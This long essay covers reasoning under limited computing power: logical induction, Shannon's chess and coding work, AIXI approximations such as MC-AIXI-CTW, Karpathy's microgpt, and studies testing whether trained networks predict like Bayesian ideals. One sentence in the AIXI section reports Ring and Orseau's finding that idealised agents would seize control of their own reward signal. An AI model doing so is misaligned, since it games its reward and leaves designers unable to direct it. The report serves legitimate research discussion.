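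Many familiar standards follow from this one. If the prices of A and not-A both stayed at 60 cents, as in the earlier ticket example, a trader could make a sure 20 cents every day, so a logical inductor's prices must eventually add up to about $1. Similarly, suppose that on day n people can bet that the 10^n-th decimal digit of π is a 7, and that no trader has a fast way to work out the digit or find a pattern. If 7s make up a tenth of these digits, the price has to approach 10 cents. If it stayed at 15 cents, a trader who kept selling would earn about 5 cents a share.

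The researchers also gave an algorithm that meets the standard. On day n it simulates the first n programs on a list of all trading programs and limits each one's bets so that it can't lose more than its budget. It then combines their orders, giving later traders on the list less influence, and looks for prices at which the combined trader can't make a significant profit whatever turns out to be true. Such prices always exist because each trader's orders must change smoothly as prices change. The algorithm finds them by brute force, which makes it too slow to be practical. *Logical Induction* says the algorithm should be compared with Solomonoff's theory, not with efficient methods for Bayesian networks.

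The time limit applies only to the traders, and the reasoner may take much longer than any of them, as AIXItl does with its competitors. The guarantee also covers only the long run. If we replaced every price in the first million days with nonsense, the market would still meet the standard, because a trader could make only a limited profit in that time. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* notes that the theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no useful estimates of how much computation the reasoner needs for a task. We therefore can't use the theory to tell whether an hour of calculation is enough to trust a probability.

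*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops a similar standard for decisions. A hypothesis recommends an action and forecasts its reward. A rational agent tests every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follows those whose forecasts of high reward come true. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between 50 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if some distant digit of π is odd. One hypothesis always recommends the ticket and forecasts 60 cents. In tests the ticket earns about 50 cents on average, so the agent stops relying on this hypothesis. Another hypothesis quickly calculates some of the digits and recommends the ticket only when the calculated digit is odd. Its forecasts of $1 come true, so the agent learns to follow it without having to know every digit of π.

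The standard also works when the environment contains a description of the agent or other agents that are trying to predict it. Assuming logical omniscience in these cases can lead to contradictions. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem about the strategies that several agents meeting the standard can settle on. Like other folk theorems, it allows many different outcomes, including cooperation in some games where each agent would gain by defecting. So knowing that the agents meet the standard is not enough to predict what they will do.

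## Machines and programs that began from an unlimited solution

An unbounded solution is a complete procedure that would solve a problem if computing power were unlimited. Levin search and AIXI are unbounded solutions to very broad problems, and neither has led to a practical method of the same breadth. For the narrower problems of chess and error correction, engineers started from a procedure that nobody could run and built machines that work extremely well. Yudkowsky and Hutter both cite game-playing programs as a precedent for AI, so it matters how much of those programs' success came from the unbounded solution.

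### Chess from Poe to Deep Blue

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Turk, a chess-playing figure that its owner exhibited as a machine. Poe argued correctly that a person was hiding inside, but he also thought he could show that no machine could play chess. Arbital's *Mechanical Turk (example)*, a page on a website that Yudkowsky helped found, sets out Poe's reasoning. Each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, so gears can carry it out, as in Charles Babbage's calculating engine. But no chess move follows necessarily from the position, and nobody knows what the opponent will do, so he concluded that the Turk was "regulated by mind, and by nothing else".

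He hadn't thought of a procedure that considers every possible reply, but Babbage had. In 1864 Babbage wrote that a machine could play any game of skill by looking for a winning move, then for threats, and then further ahead. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out the plan for computers in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). He described a machine that lists every legal move, every reply and so on, until each line of play ends in a win, a loss or a draw. The machine then works backwards from the endings to find the best first move.

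A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives 10^120. Shannon wrote that a machine checking a million lines of play a second would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move, though his figures give about 3 × 10^106 years. Hsu (2025), in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, estimates that modern hardware is about 10^8 times faster, so the first move would still take about 3 × 10^98 years. Shannon also considered a dictionary listing the right move for each of roughly 10^43 positions, which would be a Blockhead for chess, but he dismissed it as equally impractical.

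Shannon imagined two perfect chess players who look at the pieces, after which one resigns or they agree to a draw. For them, the smallest winning advantage is as good as checkmate on the next move. A limited player needs to know how easy a position is to win, and exhaustive search doesn't provide this because it only classes positions as won, drawn or lost.

Shannon therefore needed an evaluation function, which gives any position a rough score. His example gave 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small adjustments for weak pawns and freedom to move. These numbers came from human experience of the game. The machine would look a few moves ahead, score the positions it reached and work backwards from those scores. In one of his diagrams, White has three moves, and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with scores of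 +1, −7 and −6, so White chooses the first move.

Poe had also argued that the Turk couldn't be a machine because it sometimes lost. Shannon pointed out that it is much easier to design a machine that wins occasionally than one that always wins. Poe was roughly right about a machine that could complete the exhaustive search, since it would never lose a position it could have saved, but he was wrong about any chess machine that anyone could build.

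Several programmers later discovered alpha–beta pruning, which skips moves that can't affect the choice and so gives the same answer as a full search. In Shannon's diagram, suppose the machine has found that the first move is worth +1, and then finds a reply to the second move that scores −7. It can ignore the other two replies, because the second move is already worse than the first. With good luck in the order of the moves, it scores five positions instead of nine, and a search eight turns deep with 30 moves at each turn scores 1.6 million positions instead of 656 billion. But even with perfect ordering, pruning would only reduce Shannon's 10^120 lines to about 10^60, which would still take 3 × 10^46 years to search.

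In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. It examined about 200 million positions a second on specially designed chips, and grandmasters had helped tune its evaluation function, which had thousands of features. Shannon had written in Scientific American in 1950 that the chief weakness of a chess machine was that it wouldn't learn from its mistakes. AlphaZero removed that weakness by learning its evaluation function from games against itself. In 2017 it beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, while examining about a thousandth as many positions.

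The exhaustive search gave programmers an exact definition of a good move and the method of working backwards, which Deep Blue still used. They had to develop the evaluation function, the pruning and the hardware themselves.

### The case for starting with unlimited computing power

Yudkowsky recommends a method he calls unbounded analysis. He argues that if someone can't solve a problem even with unlimited computing power, they can't solve it with a real computer, and they are probably confused about what the problem is. Poe was confused in this way about chess, whereas Shannon knew what his machine should calculate and lacked only a fast enough way to do it. Yudkowsky accepts that getting from an unbounded solution to a practical one can still take decades and may require new basic ideas.

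A solution that assumes unlimited computing power must be specific enough to write as a program. Yudkowsky imagines a philosopher who says that a chess program should choose the move with the greatest "ideal goodness", represented by a Greek letter. The formula looks rigorous, but a programmer couldn't implement it because it gives no way to calculate goodness. Exhaustive search can be programmed because the rules of chess specify every step.

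He also warns of several ways the method can go wrong:

- Nobody can run the program, so mistakes that a trial run would expose may go unnoticed.
- Researchers may simplify away the part they wanted to understand. Suppose they ask how an AI could safely design its own successor, and answer that it should simulate the successor exactly. The AI would then have to be larger than its successor, which rules out the interesting cases.
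- They may hide the difficulty in a term that nobody can calculate. AIXI treats itself as separate from its environment, so it has no way to represent an anvil falling on its own hardware. Adding a term for "expected damage to the agent" doesn't help unless somebody explains how to work it out.

A paper that was very easy to write is often a sign of the last two mistakes. As a remedy, Yudkowsky recommends stating exactly what is missing and requiring it in the next attempt.

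Yudkowsky's basic premise is correct, since any program that runs on a laptop would also run on an unlimited computer. But people don't necessarily have to find the unlimited version first. Programmers trained networks to recognise cats before anyone could write down, even for an unlimited computer, what makes something a picture of a cat. Chess suits Yudkowsky's method unusually well because its rules define exactly what counts as winning.

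One online critic mocked the idea that AIXI had reduced AI to an engineering problem. By the same reasoning, he said, he could solve resurrection with a program that tries every possible brain until it finds the dead person's. The parody isn't quite fair, because his program has no way to tell when it has found the right brain, while a chess program can detect checkmate. But he was right that writing down a search through every possibility may bring us very little closer to a practical method.

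Yudkowsky also values AIXI because its definition is exact enough for people to prove what would go wrong with it. In 2011, for example, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed that several kinds of idealised agent would take control of their own reward signal instead of earning rewards as their designers intended.

### Codes that nobody could decode

Two years before his chess paper, Shannon published an unbounded solution to another problem, sending messages over a noisy channel. If a channel flips 1% of the bits at random, the sender can repeat each bit three times and the receiver can take the majority. This lowers the error rate to about 0.03%, but the message takes three times as long to send. More repetition reduces errors further but makes the message take even longer.

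In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon proved that every channel has a capacity, and that at any speed below it there are codes that make errors as rare as you like. The channel in the example has a capacity of about 0.92 message bits per bit sent.

Shannon chose the code at random in his proof. Suppose each message has 500 bits, and we give each of the 2^500 possible messages its own random 1,000-bit codeword. Noise will flip about ten bits of a codeword, so roughly 2^80 strings are plausible originals for the received string. Any other codeword has a 2^80/2^1000 chance of being among them. Since there are about 2^500 other codewords, the chance of confusing the message with another is around 2^(−420), as long as the noise flips about as many bits as expected. Shannon averaged the error over all random codes and found that it shrinks towards zero as the codewords get longer.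 At least one code must be as good as the average, and he noted that nearly all of them are close to ideal.

Nobody could use a code like this. The simplest decoder compares the received string with all 2^500 codewords. Writing down the code would take a table with 2^500 entries, because random strings have no shorter description. The proof fits on a page, but Shannon admitted that following it to build a code was "generally impractical".

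Making codes that worked almost as well took about half a century. According to *Channel Coding* (Costello and Forney, 2006), researchers first turned to algebraic codes, whose designers try to make the codewords differ from one another in as many places as possible. Some of these codes had fast decoders, but they never came close to Shannon's limit. One reason was that the decoders usually rounded each incoming signal to a 0 or a 1, which lost information about how clear the signal had been. For an error rate of one in 100,000, sending bits with no code takes about six times the minimum energy per bit set by Shannon's limit. A well-known code by Marcel Golay, decoded with rounding, needs about 40% less energy than sending bits with no code, which is still far above the minimum.

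Researchers who stayed closer to Shannon's random codes eventually succeeded. In 1960 Robert Gallager invented low-density parity-check codes, which use many checks, each requiring a small group of bits, chosen more or less at random, to contain an even number of 1s. The decoder starts with a probability for each bit and repeatedly adjusts the probabilities to fit the checks. Each round takes work proportional to the number of bits, instead of 2^500 comparisons. The computers of the time struggled even with this, and most engineers forgot about the codes. In 1993 Claude Berrou and his colleagues introduced turbo codes, which needed only about 17% more power (0.7 decibels) than the theoretical minimum. Other researchers then rediscovered Gallager's codes and got closer still.

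Shannon's proof gave engineers a target rate and a hint that good codes should look random, but no decoder. Gallager's decoder approximates Bayesian inference, which is NP-hard for networks in general, but engineers can choose codes for which the approximation works well. Weather forecasters can't choose the weather to suit their algorithms, so success with codes is weaker evidence about prediction than it might seem.

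### AIXI on a workstation

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes MC-AIXI-CTW, the first approximation of AIXI that could learn several different games on an ordinary computer. Unlike AIXItl, MC-AIXI-CTW doesn't search through programs.

It uses context trees in place of programs. A context tree predicts the next bit from the most recent bits. A very small tree might give one probability that the next bit is 1 if the last bit was 0, and another if the last bit was 1. Larger trees use more of the preceding bits. There are 458,330 trees that use at most the last five bits. Some experiments allowed trees that use up to the last 96 bits, and the number of such trees has more than 10^28 digits.

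Frans Willems and his colleagues had published a way to combine all these trees in 1995, as a method of compressing data. At each branching point, the method averages the predictions made by stopping there and by looking one bit further back. Because the trees share branches, the computer updates only 97 points for each new bit, and the result is an exact weighted average of every tree's prediction. Simpler trees start with more weight, as shorter programs do in Solomonoff's formula.

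The agent also replaces exhaustive planning with sampling, using a version of a 2006 search method that had greatly improved computer Go. Before each action, it simulates between 250 and 25,000 possible futures, depending on the game, using the trees to predict what will happen. It tries promising actions more often in these simulations, then picks the action with the best average result.

After a period of learning, Veness and colleagues measured the agent's average reward over 5,000 cycles. These are some of their results:

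| Game | Average reward per cycle | Cycles of experience | Search time per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | 1.28 | 2,500 | 0.5 seconds |
| Tiger | 1.12 | 25,000 | 10.6 seconds |
| Extended tiger | 3.97 | 50,000 | 12.6 seconds |
| Noughts and crosses | 0.60 | 500,000 | 4.1 seconds |
| Kuhn poker | 0.06 | 5,000,000 | 0.1 seconds |

In the tiger game, there is a tiger behind one door and a pot of gold behind another. Opening the tiger's door loses 100 points and opening the other earns 10. The agent can also listen, which loses 1 point and locates the tiger correctly 85% of the time. Opening a door after a single report would lose 6.5 points on average. The best strategy is to keep listening until one door has been reported as the tiger's two more times than the other, which earns about 1.08 points per cycle in the long run. The agent's 1.12 points per cycle is as good as this, allowing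 for luck.

The agent also did nearly as well as possible in the other games, but it learned slowly. Although Kuhn poker uses only three cards, the agent needed five million cycles to reach the best possible average of 1/18 of a point per round. In noughts and crosses, it needed half a million cycles to play well against an opponent who moved at random.

Veness and colleagues also tried a much simpler planner, which did about as well in most of the games. The main exception was the extended tiger game, in which the agent must listen while sitting and then stand up before opening a door. The simple planner scored −0.97 there. They suggested that most of their test games depended more on learning a good model than on planning ahead.

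The hardest test was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent received only 16 bits of information about nearby walls, food and ghosts. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts, but it didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

This agent lacks much of AIXI's generality. A very short program can express the rule that each bit in a sequence is the same as the one 200 places earlier, but a tree limited to 96 bits can't. Veness and colleagues said it would be unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound. They also had to make it try random actions, because an agent that plans only a few steps ahead rarely detects the benefit of exploring, whereas AIXI explores when it expects the knowledge to be useful later.

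The program came about ten years after AIXI's formula, which supplied its overall design. The two methods that made the program run came from data compression and computer Go.

Some later versions got further by relying on other methods or on more human knowledge. In 2016 Marc Bellemare and his colleagues used a related tree model to measure how unfamiliar each screen of an Atari game was, and rewarded a neural network for reaching unfamiliar ones. In *Montezuma's Revenge* the network explored 15 rooms, compared with 2 without the extra reward. In 2022 Samuel Yang-Zhao, Tianyu Wang and Kee Siong Ng tested an AIXI approximation on controlling simulated epidemics. People supplied logical statements for describing the situation, and the program selected the useful ones and passed them to a context tree.

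Joel Veness and David Silver, who helped develop MC-AIXI-CTW, also worked on DQN, a Google DeepMind program that learned to play 49 Atari games from screen pixels. DQN used a neural network, with no mixture of models and no planning.

### Short programs that learn long ones

Large neural networks are the most successful learning programs so far, and their designers didn't create them by scaling down AIXI. But their learning algorithm is short, as believers in a simple theory of intelligence might hope. Karpathy's *microgpt*, released in February 2026, is a 200-line Python program that includes everything needed to train a small version of GPT and generate text with it. It imports only three of Python's standard modules, as Julio notes in *Demystifying AI*.

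Karpathy trained it on 32,000 first names. The network starts with random numbers for its parameters. For each letter of a name, it gives a probability to every possible next letter, and the program then adjusts the parameters to make the actual next letter more likely. After a thousand names, the loss had fallen from about 4.8 bits per letter to 3.4, and the network could invent names such as "kamon" and "karia". He compares it with the models that companies sell:

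| | microgpt | A large commercial model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 32,000 names | trillions of words and word pieces |
| Parameters | 4,192 | hundreds of billions |
| Computing | about a minute on a laptop | thousands of processors for months |

A learning program can therefore be much shorter than the model it produces. A large model with 200 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes 3.2 trillion bits to store, but the main steps of its training fit in 200 lines. Someone who already has the training data could describe the model briefly by giving the training program and its random seed, but they would have to repeat the training to get the model from that description. Like the table of factors that a short program can print, the model stores the results of a long computation.

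This partly reconciles Kosoy's position with Ngo's. The 200 lines briefly describe how the parameters change during training, but they don't specify which facts about the world a large model will know or how it will use them.

Karpathy says that the file contains the whole algorithm and that "Everything else is just efficiency," but efficiency matters a great deal for large models. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each piece of text, which puts microgpt at around three million operations a second. At that speed, training a model with 200 billion parameters on ten trillion pieces of text would take about 130 billion years, roughly nine times the age of the universe. Microgpt is a design for a large language model if we ignore running time, but in practice, at that scale, it is another unbounded solution.

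Faster programs are longer because they use extra code to save time, as with matrix multiplication. *nanochat* (Willison, 2025) describes an earlier program by Karpathy that trains a simple chatbot in four hours for about $100. The program has around 8,000 lines and also relies on PyTorch, a machine learning library with far more code.

Even a 200-line file would be far too long to find by blind search. If someone could compress it to 20,000 bits, Levin search would still run it for only one step in every 2^20,000. Researchers found the individual parts over several decades, largely by trial and error, and Karpathy worked for about ten years to reduce them to their essentials. The practical systems therefore came before the short program, whereas in chess they came after it.

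Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that, over 70 years of AI research, short, general methods that make good use of growing computing power have usually beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of the subject. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He says that building in human knowledge helps at first but later holds researchers back. He thinks the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so designers should build in only the methods for discovering them, mainly search and learning.

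Some of Sutton's examples are less clear than he suggests. Deep Blue used a great deal of human chess knowledge as well as an enormous search. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton that people had carefully designed the networks that recognise images, and had built in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears. Sutton's lesson also doesn't favour every general method. Levin search is extremely general and can use any amount of computing power, but it gains very little from each increase, since a computer a thousand times faster can only reach programs about ten bits longer. The methods that won were general and improved noticeably with the computers people could afford.

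### Whether Solomonoff's theory helped

Neither Sutton nor Karpathy mentions Solomonoff. Karpathy's step-by-step version of microgpt begins with a table of how often each letter follows another, which is one of the ways Shannon imitated English in 1948. Log loss also comes from Shannon's theory, where it measures the length of an efficient code. Both ideas predate Solomonoff's 1964 paper, so language models could have developed much as they did without it.

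There is some evidence that Solomonoff's theory influenced practical work. In 1978 Jorma Rissanen, drawing on Kolmogorov complexity, proposed choosing the statistical model that gives the shortest combined description of the model and the data. Legg regards this principle as a special case of Solomonoff's theory. In 1993 Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp used it to train neural networks whose parameters take fewer bits to describe. Legg co-founded DeepMind, so the theory may have affected which problems people there thought worth attempting, but this is hard to show from the programs they built.

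Other connections to the theory came after the systems were built. In a 2023 talk, after GPT-4 had come out, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, used Kolmogorov complexity to explain why networks learn so much from unlabelled data. Such an explanation could be correct, but it isn't evidence that the theory helped anyone design GPT-4.

### Choosing the cases afterwards

People remember Shannon's work on chess and codes partly because engineers eventually succeeded, and a list of only those two cases makes unbounded solutions look like a reliable first step. Other unbounded solutions have led to much less. People have known about trial division for more than two thousand years, but nobody has published a polynomial-time factoring method for ordinary computers. The Schrödinger equation has in principle provided a way to calculate protein shapes since 1926, but AlphaFold 2, another DeepMind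 program, accurately predicted many of them in 2020 by learning from known proteins, not by simplifying the equation.

The length of the delay also depends on which events one chooses:

| Unbounded solution | Later success | Years between |
|---|---|---|
| Babbage on games, 1864 | Deep Blue, 1997 | 133 |
| Shannon on chess, 1950 | Deep Blue, 1997 | 47 |
| Shannon on codes, 1948 | Gallager's codes, 1960 | 12 |
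| Shannon on codes, 1948 | turbo codes, 1993 | 45 |
| Solomonoff on prediction, 1964 | GPT-3, 2020 | 56 |

The last row would count as a success for Solomonoff's theory only if the theory had helped people build GPT-3, and there is little sign that it did. A supporter and a critic could disagree about whether to include the row while agreeing on all the dates.

Selection bias can also understate the value of unbounded analysis, because later engineers may take for granted the clarity an early theory provided and forget where it came from. Few people who write chess programs today would think to credit the idea of a search tree. A fairer test would be to list every unbounded solution published by some date, such as 1975, and find out what happened to each. The list would include Levin search as well as Shannon's codes.

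## Trained neural networks measured against the ideal

Training a neural network might produce something that predicts like Solomonoff induction, even though researchers didn't develop neural networks by simplifying it. They can test this in small cases. They generate data from a source whose best possible predictions they can calculate, train a network on the data, and measure how much higher the network's loss is, in bits, than the loss of those predictions.

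The training objective gives good reason to expect a close match. Suppose each training sequence comes from a source picked at random from some family, and the network is trained to minimize log loss on the next symbol. The predictions with the lowest expected loss are then the exact Bayesian ones, where the hypotheses are the sources in the family and the prior is how often each is picked. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) gives a short proof that applies to every kind of network, but it doesn't establish how close a network of a given size will get.

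In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained one small transformer on coins that came up 1 either 20% or 80% of the time, and another on coins that could have any bias. After ten 1s in a row, an exact Bayesian predictor with the first prior gives another 1 a probability of just under 0.8, because no coin in that family comes up 1 more often than that. With the second prior, the probability is 11/12, or about 0.92. When both networks predicted 256 tosses of 20% and 80% coins, the first network's loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The difference between the two exact Bayesian predictors was 2.290 bits, so the first network gained as much from its narrower prior as an exact predictor would, to within the measurement error of 0.015 bits.

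### Two results from 2024

Grégoire Delétang and his colleagues at Google DeepMind used language models to compress files. Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor that uses about −log₂ p bits for a symbol to which the predictor gave probability p. The size of the compressed file is therefore the predictor's total log loss. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recordings of speech to 16.4%. PNG and FLAC, which are designed for images and sound, compressed them to 58.5% and 30.3%.

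These figures leave out the size of the model. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, while each set of test data was one gigabyte. Sending the model along with the compressed file would therefore take more data than sending the original. Solomonoff's weighting does count the model's length. The experiment shows that patterns learned from text also help compress pictures and sound, but it doesn't show that the model had found short descriptions of either.

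In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tried to approximate Solomonoff induction itself with neural networks. They generated random programs for a universal machine, ran each for a limited number of steps, and trained networks to predict the output. Training to minimise log loss on such data pushes a network towards a limited version of the ideal that mixes all programs up to a certain length and running time. Nobody could calculate the ideal's loss, so the researchers compared the networks with an upper bound on it, based on the length of the program behind each sequence. The networks' loss was lower than the bound, but this doesn't show that they did better than the ideal, whose loss may also be well below the bound because many other programs can print the same output.

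### Small networks and exact answers

Most later work has been narrower, comparing a network with the Bayesian predictor for a class of hypotheses small enough that the predictor can be calculated exactly.

In one task from Agarwal and colleagues, a secret rule pairs each of twenty inputs with a different one of twenty outputs. The network receives some of the pairs and has to predict the output for a new input. There are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10^18, possible rules, too many for the network to memorise. After five pairs, 15 outputs remain possible, and the exact answer gives each a probability of 1/15, an uncertainty of 3.9 bits. A transformer with 2.67 million parameters matched the exact uncertainty to within 0.003 bits on average.

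In another task, a hidden process moves at random among five states and produces a symbol at each step, with new probabilities for every sequence. A Bayesian revises its probabilities for the hidden state after each symbol. A transformer differed from the Bayesian by only 0.000075 bits on sequences of the length it had trained on.

The type of network matters a great deal. Agarwal and colleagues separately compared networks of similar size, including an LSTM, an older design that reads one symbol at a time into a fixed-size memory, and Mamba, a newer design of the same general kind. They also tried a plain layered network with neither attention nor memory.

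| Network | Error on secret rules | Error on hidden states | Recall of a stored pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 bits | 0.049 bits | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 bits | 0.024 bits | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 bits | 0.411 bits | 0.5% |
| Plain layered network | 1.85 bits | 0.40 bits | chance |

For each task, all four networks had the same training objective, and the exact Bayesian answer is the best solution to that objective. The objective therefore can't explain why the LSTM did well in the first column and failed in the others. The LSTM could keep a list of used outputs, but it didn't learn to update beliefs about a moving state or to look up one of 16 pairs.

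Feder and Urbanke made the structure harder to find. Each symbol in their data stood for a pair of values that changed independently of each other, but the code linking pairs to the 16 symbols was new in every sequence. A predictor that works out the code has to learn only a 2 × 2 and an 8 × 8 table of probabilities, instead of a 16 × 16 table. After 1,024 symbols, an exact Bayesian predictor that is told a code exists has a regret of 0.038 bits per symbol relative to a predictor that is given the source, and one that ignores the code has a regret of 0.124. Transformers with two layers had regrets of 0.143 and 0.134 in two runs, as if they weren't using the code. Transformers with eight layers and more training reached 0.040 in both runs.

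Feder and Urbanke also tested networks on data that broke the assumptions of their training. They trained one network on sources with a fixed code, then scrambled the labels. They calculated that a Bayesian who kept assuming the old code would indefinitely lose 2.237 bits per symbol more than someone who knew the source. The network lost 2.309. They also predicted that replacing both halves of a source midway through a sequence would add 0.345 bits of loss, twice as much as replacing one half, and measured 0.350. These matching errors are better evidence that the networks behave like the Bayesian than matching successes would be. Many methods do well on familiar data, but there is no obvious reason why an unrelated method should fail by the same amount.

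All these ideals are much weaker than Solomonoff's. The Bayesian in the last experiment considers only pairs of probability tables, so it could never learn a sequence that marks the prime numbers. A network that matches this Bayesian has learned one family of sources very well.

### A short rule that the networks missed

A universal predictor also has to choose between families of rules. Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) tested this in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, using rules on the numbers 0 to 15. Half the time the rule added a secret number to every input, wrapping around at 16, and half the time it was an arbitrary one-to-one rule. There are 16 rules of the first kind and about 2 × 10^13 of the second, so it soon becomes unlikely that an arbitrary rule would match addition by chance. The exact probability that the rule is addition is 0.5 after one input-output pair, 0.94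 after a second pair that fits the same secret number, and 0.995 after a third.

Small transformers learned to make this choice when each label always stood for the same number. The results were different when the labels changed with every sequence:

| Rule to recognise | Error with fixed labels | Error with labels reshuffled each time |
|---|---|---|
| Add a secret number | 0.12 bits | 1.28 bits |
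| Swap the symbols in pairs | 0.011 bits | 0.009 bits |
| Multiply by one secret number and add another | 1.11 bits | also fails |

In the reshuffled version of the addition task, each sequence began with a list of the new labels in order, so a Bayesian would have done just as well as before. Making the network 112 times larger only reduced the error from 1.28 to 1.17 bits. A separate network learned to read the list perfectly, but a network that had to read the list and then add was right only 18.6% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. Swapping was easy in both versions because it requires no arithmetic, since if 3 goes to 9, then 9 goes to 3, whatever the labels mean.

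The last row is the most relevant to description length. "Multiply by a and add b" takes only a few more bits to state than "add c". With 17 numbers there are only 272 such rules, and after four pairs that fit one of them, an exact Bayesian is about 99.5% sure that the rule is of this kind. Yet networks with 25 million parameters showed no sign of detecting such rules in any of eight runs, although a network of that size came within 0.008 bits of the ideal on addition. Recognising a multiply-and-add rule involves division with wrap-around, which takes more steps than the subtraction needed to recognise addition.

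Solomonoff's formula would penalize the rule these networks missed by a few bits for its length and not at all for its extra steps. What the networks learn seems to depend heavily on which calculations training can discover. They may still be able to learn the rule, since Dalal and colleagues didn't try the gradual training schedule that had sped up learning of the addition rule.

### What matching outputs leaves open

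In the task with secret pairings, the exact Bayesian answer is an average over up to 2.4 × 10^18 rules, but it always gives equal probability to each output that hasn't appeared yet. A person could therefore find it by crossing off used outputs, without considering any complete rule. A network that gives the right answer may be doing the same. This method works for secret pairings but wouldn't help with a different family of rules.

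An experiment with hidden states shows how misleading a match can be. Agarwal and colleagues trained a second transformer with attention switched off in its top two layers, and tested both networks on sequences longer than those in training:

| Length of sequence | Full transformer | No attention in top two layers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (as in training) | 0.000075 bits | 0.0016 bits |
| 30 | 0.013 bits | 0.56 bits |
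| 50 | 0.029 bits | 1.79 bits |

Both networks look almost exactly Bayesian at length 20. At length 50, the second network is badly wrong, on a task where uncertainty can't exceed about 2.3 bits. The full transformer had evidently learned something closer to a rule that also works on longer sequences.

A Bayesian can update after each piece of evidence and carry the result forward, or store all the evidence and process it at once, and get the same answer either way. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) investigated which method a language model uses after being trained to make Bayesian recommendations over five rounds of feedback. The researchers blocked some of the connections through which later parts of the text draw on earlier ones. When the model could use only the previous round's feedback at each step, its accuracy, measured against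 the Bayesian answer, fell by 28%. When it could look back at all the feedback at the end but couldn't build up an answer along the way, accuracy fell by 16%. The model therefore seems to rely more on going back over the evidence, though neither method fully describes what it does, since both restrictions reduced accuracy.

A direct imitation of Solomonoff induction is even less likely. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that the obvious way to build their limited version of it into a network would require the network to be wide enough to run many programs in parallel and to have as many layers as the programs take steps. A network with a fixed, modest number of layers has to find shortcuts.

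### Whether language models are consistent with any prior

Nobody can write down the right hypotheses and prior for ordinary text, so there is no exact answer to compare a large language model with. But Bayesian updating follows some rules whatever the prior is. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses one of these rules to test in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from its prompt without any change to its parameters.

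Falck and his colleagues use the example of a drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. A model given these results might predict a 60% chance of recovery for patient 51. It could then generate results for patients 51 to 99 and predict the result for patient 100. An individual prediction may be higher or lower, but the average over many generated continuations should still be 60%, because generated results provide no evidence. The researchers tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simple artificial data. Predictions stayed steady over short continuations but drifted over longer ones, and the researchers concluded that in-context learning isn't Bayesian.

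Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) examined a closely related failure in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*. Transformers often change their predictions when the same examples appear in a different order, which a Bayesian wouldn't do if the order carried no information. They argue that any departure from a Bayesian predictor adds a definite, measurable number of bits to the description of the data, so the order effects don't simply refute the Bayesian account. They traced these effects to the way transformers represent position.

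The models' predictions were closer to Bayesian predictions than to plain counting, especially when there was little data. After a single success, counting gives the next trial a 100% chance of success. A standard Bayesian rule, named after Krichevsky and Trofimov, gives (s + ½)/(n + 1) after s successes in n trials, which is 75% in this case. Measuring the distance from a Bayesian predictor is a sensible way to describe a system that is roughly but not exactly Bayesian, but it makes the claim harder to disprove, since every predictor is some number of bits away from a Bayesian one.

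Larger models do better on a different test. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) measured the correlation between how much a model's probabilities changed after new evidence and how much they should have changed. The correlation rose with the logarithm of parameter count and with scores on standard benchmarks, across five model families. But a correlation can be perfect even if every update is half as large as it should be.

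Results also depend on how the test is designed. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reads a model's probabilities directly instead of estimating them from sampled answers, so sampling noise can't be mistaken for drift. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) asks for related probabilities both in separate chats and within one chat. Consistency across chats is a stricter requirement, because a model has no access in one chat to its answers in another.

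These tests can show that a model isn't Bayesian, but passing them all doesn't show that its prior favours short programs, as the prior in Solomonoff induction does. A program that gives every outcome a probability of one half, whatever the evidence, would also pass, because it is consistent with a prior that contains only fair coins.

### Accuracy against complexity

Two lines of work from 2025 test for that preference more directly. Daniel Wurgaft and his colleagues studied networks that learn from a limited set of sources, such as 64 urns with different mixtures of coloured balls. Such a network can memorise the 64 mixtures and work out which urn the balls came from, or it can learn to estimate any mixture from the balls drawn so far. Both methods are Bayesian, with different priors. Memorising is more accurate on the training urns but requires a longer description.

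Wurgaft and colleagues modelled each network's predictions as a weighted average of the two methods. The weight on a method grew with the loss it had saved during training and shrank with its complexity. Suppose memorising saves 0.01 bits per training sequence but takes 5,000 more bits to describe. The total saving exceeds the extra description length only after 500,000 sequences, so a network should generalise at first and start memorising later. With twice as many urns, the description is longer and the saving per sequence is smaller, so the switch should come more than twice as late. The researchers found this kind of delay. After they fitted a few constants, their model predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly throughout training in three types of task.

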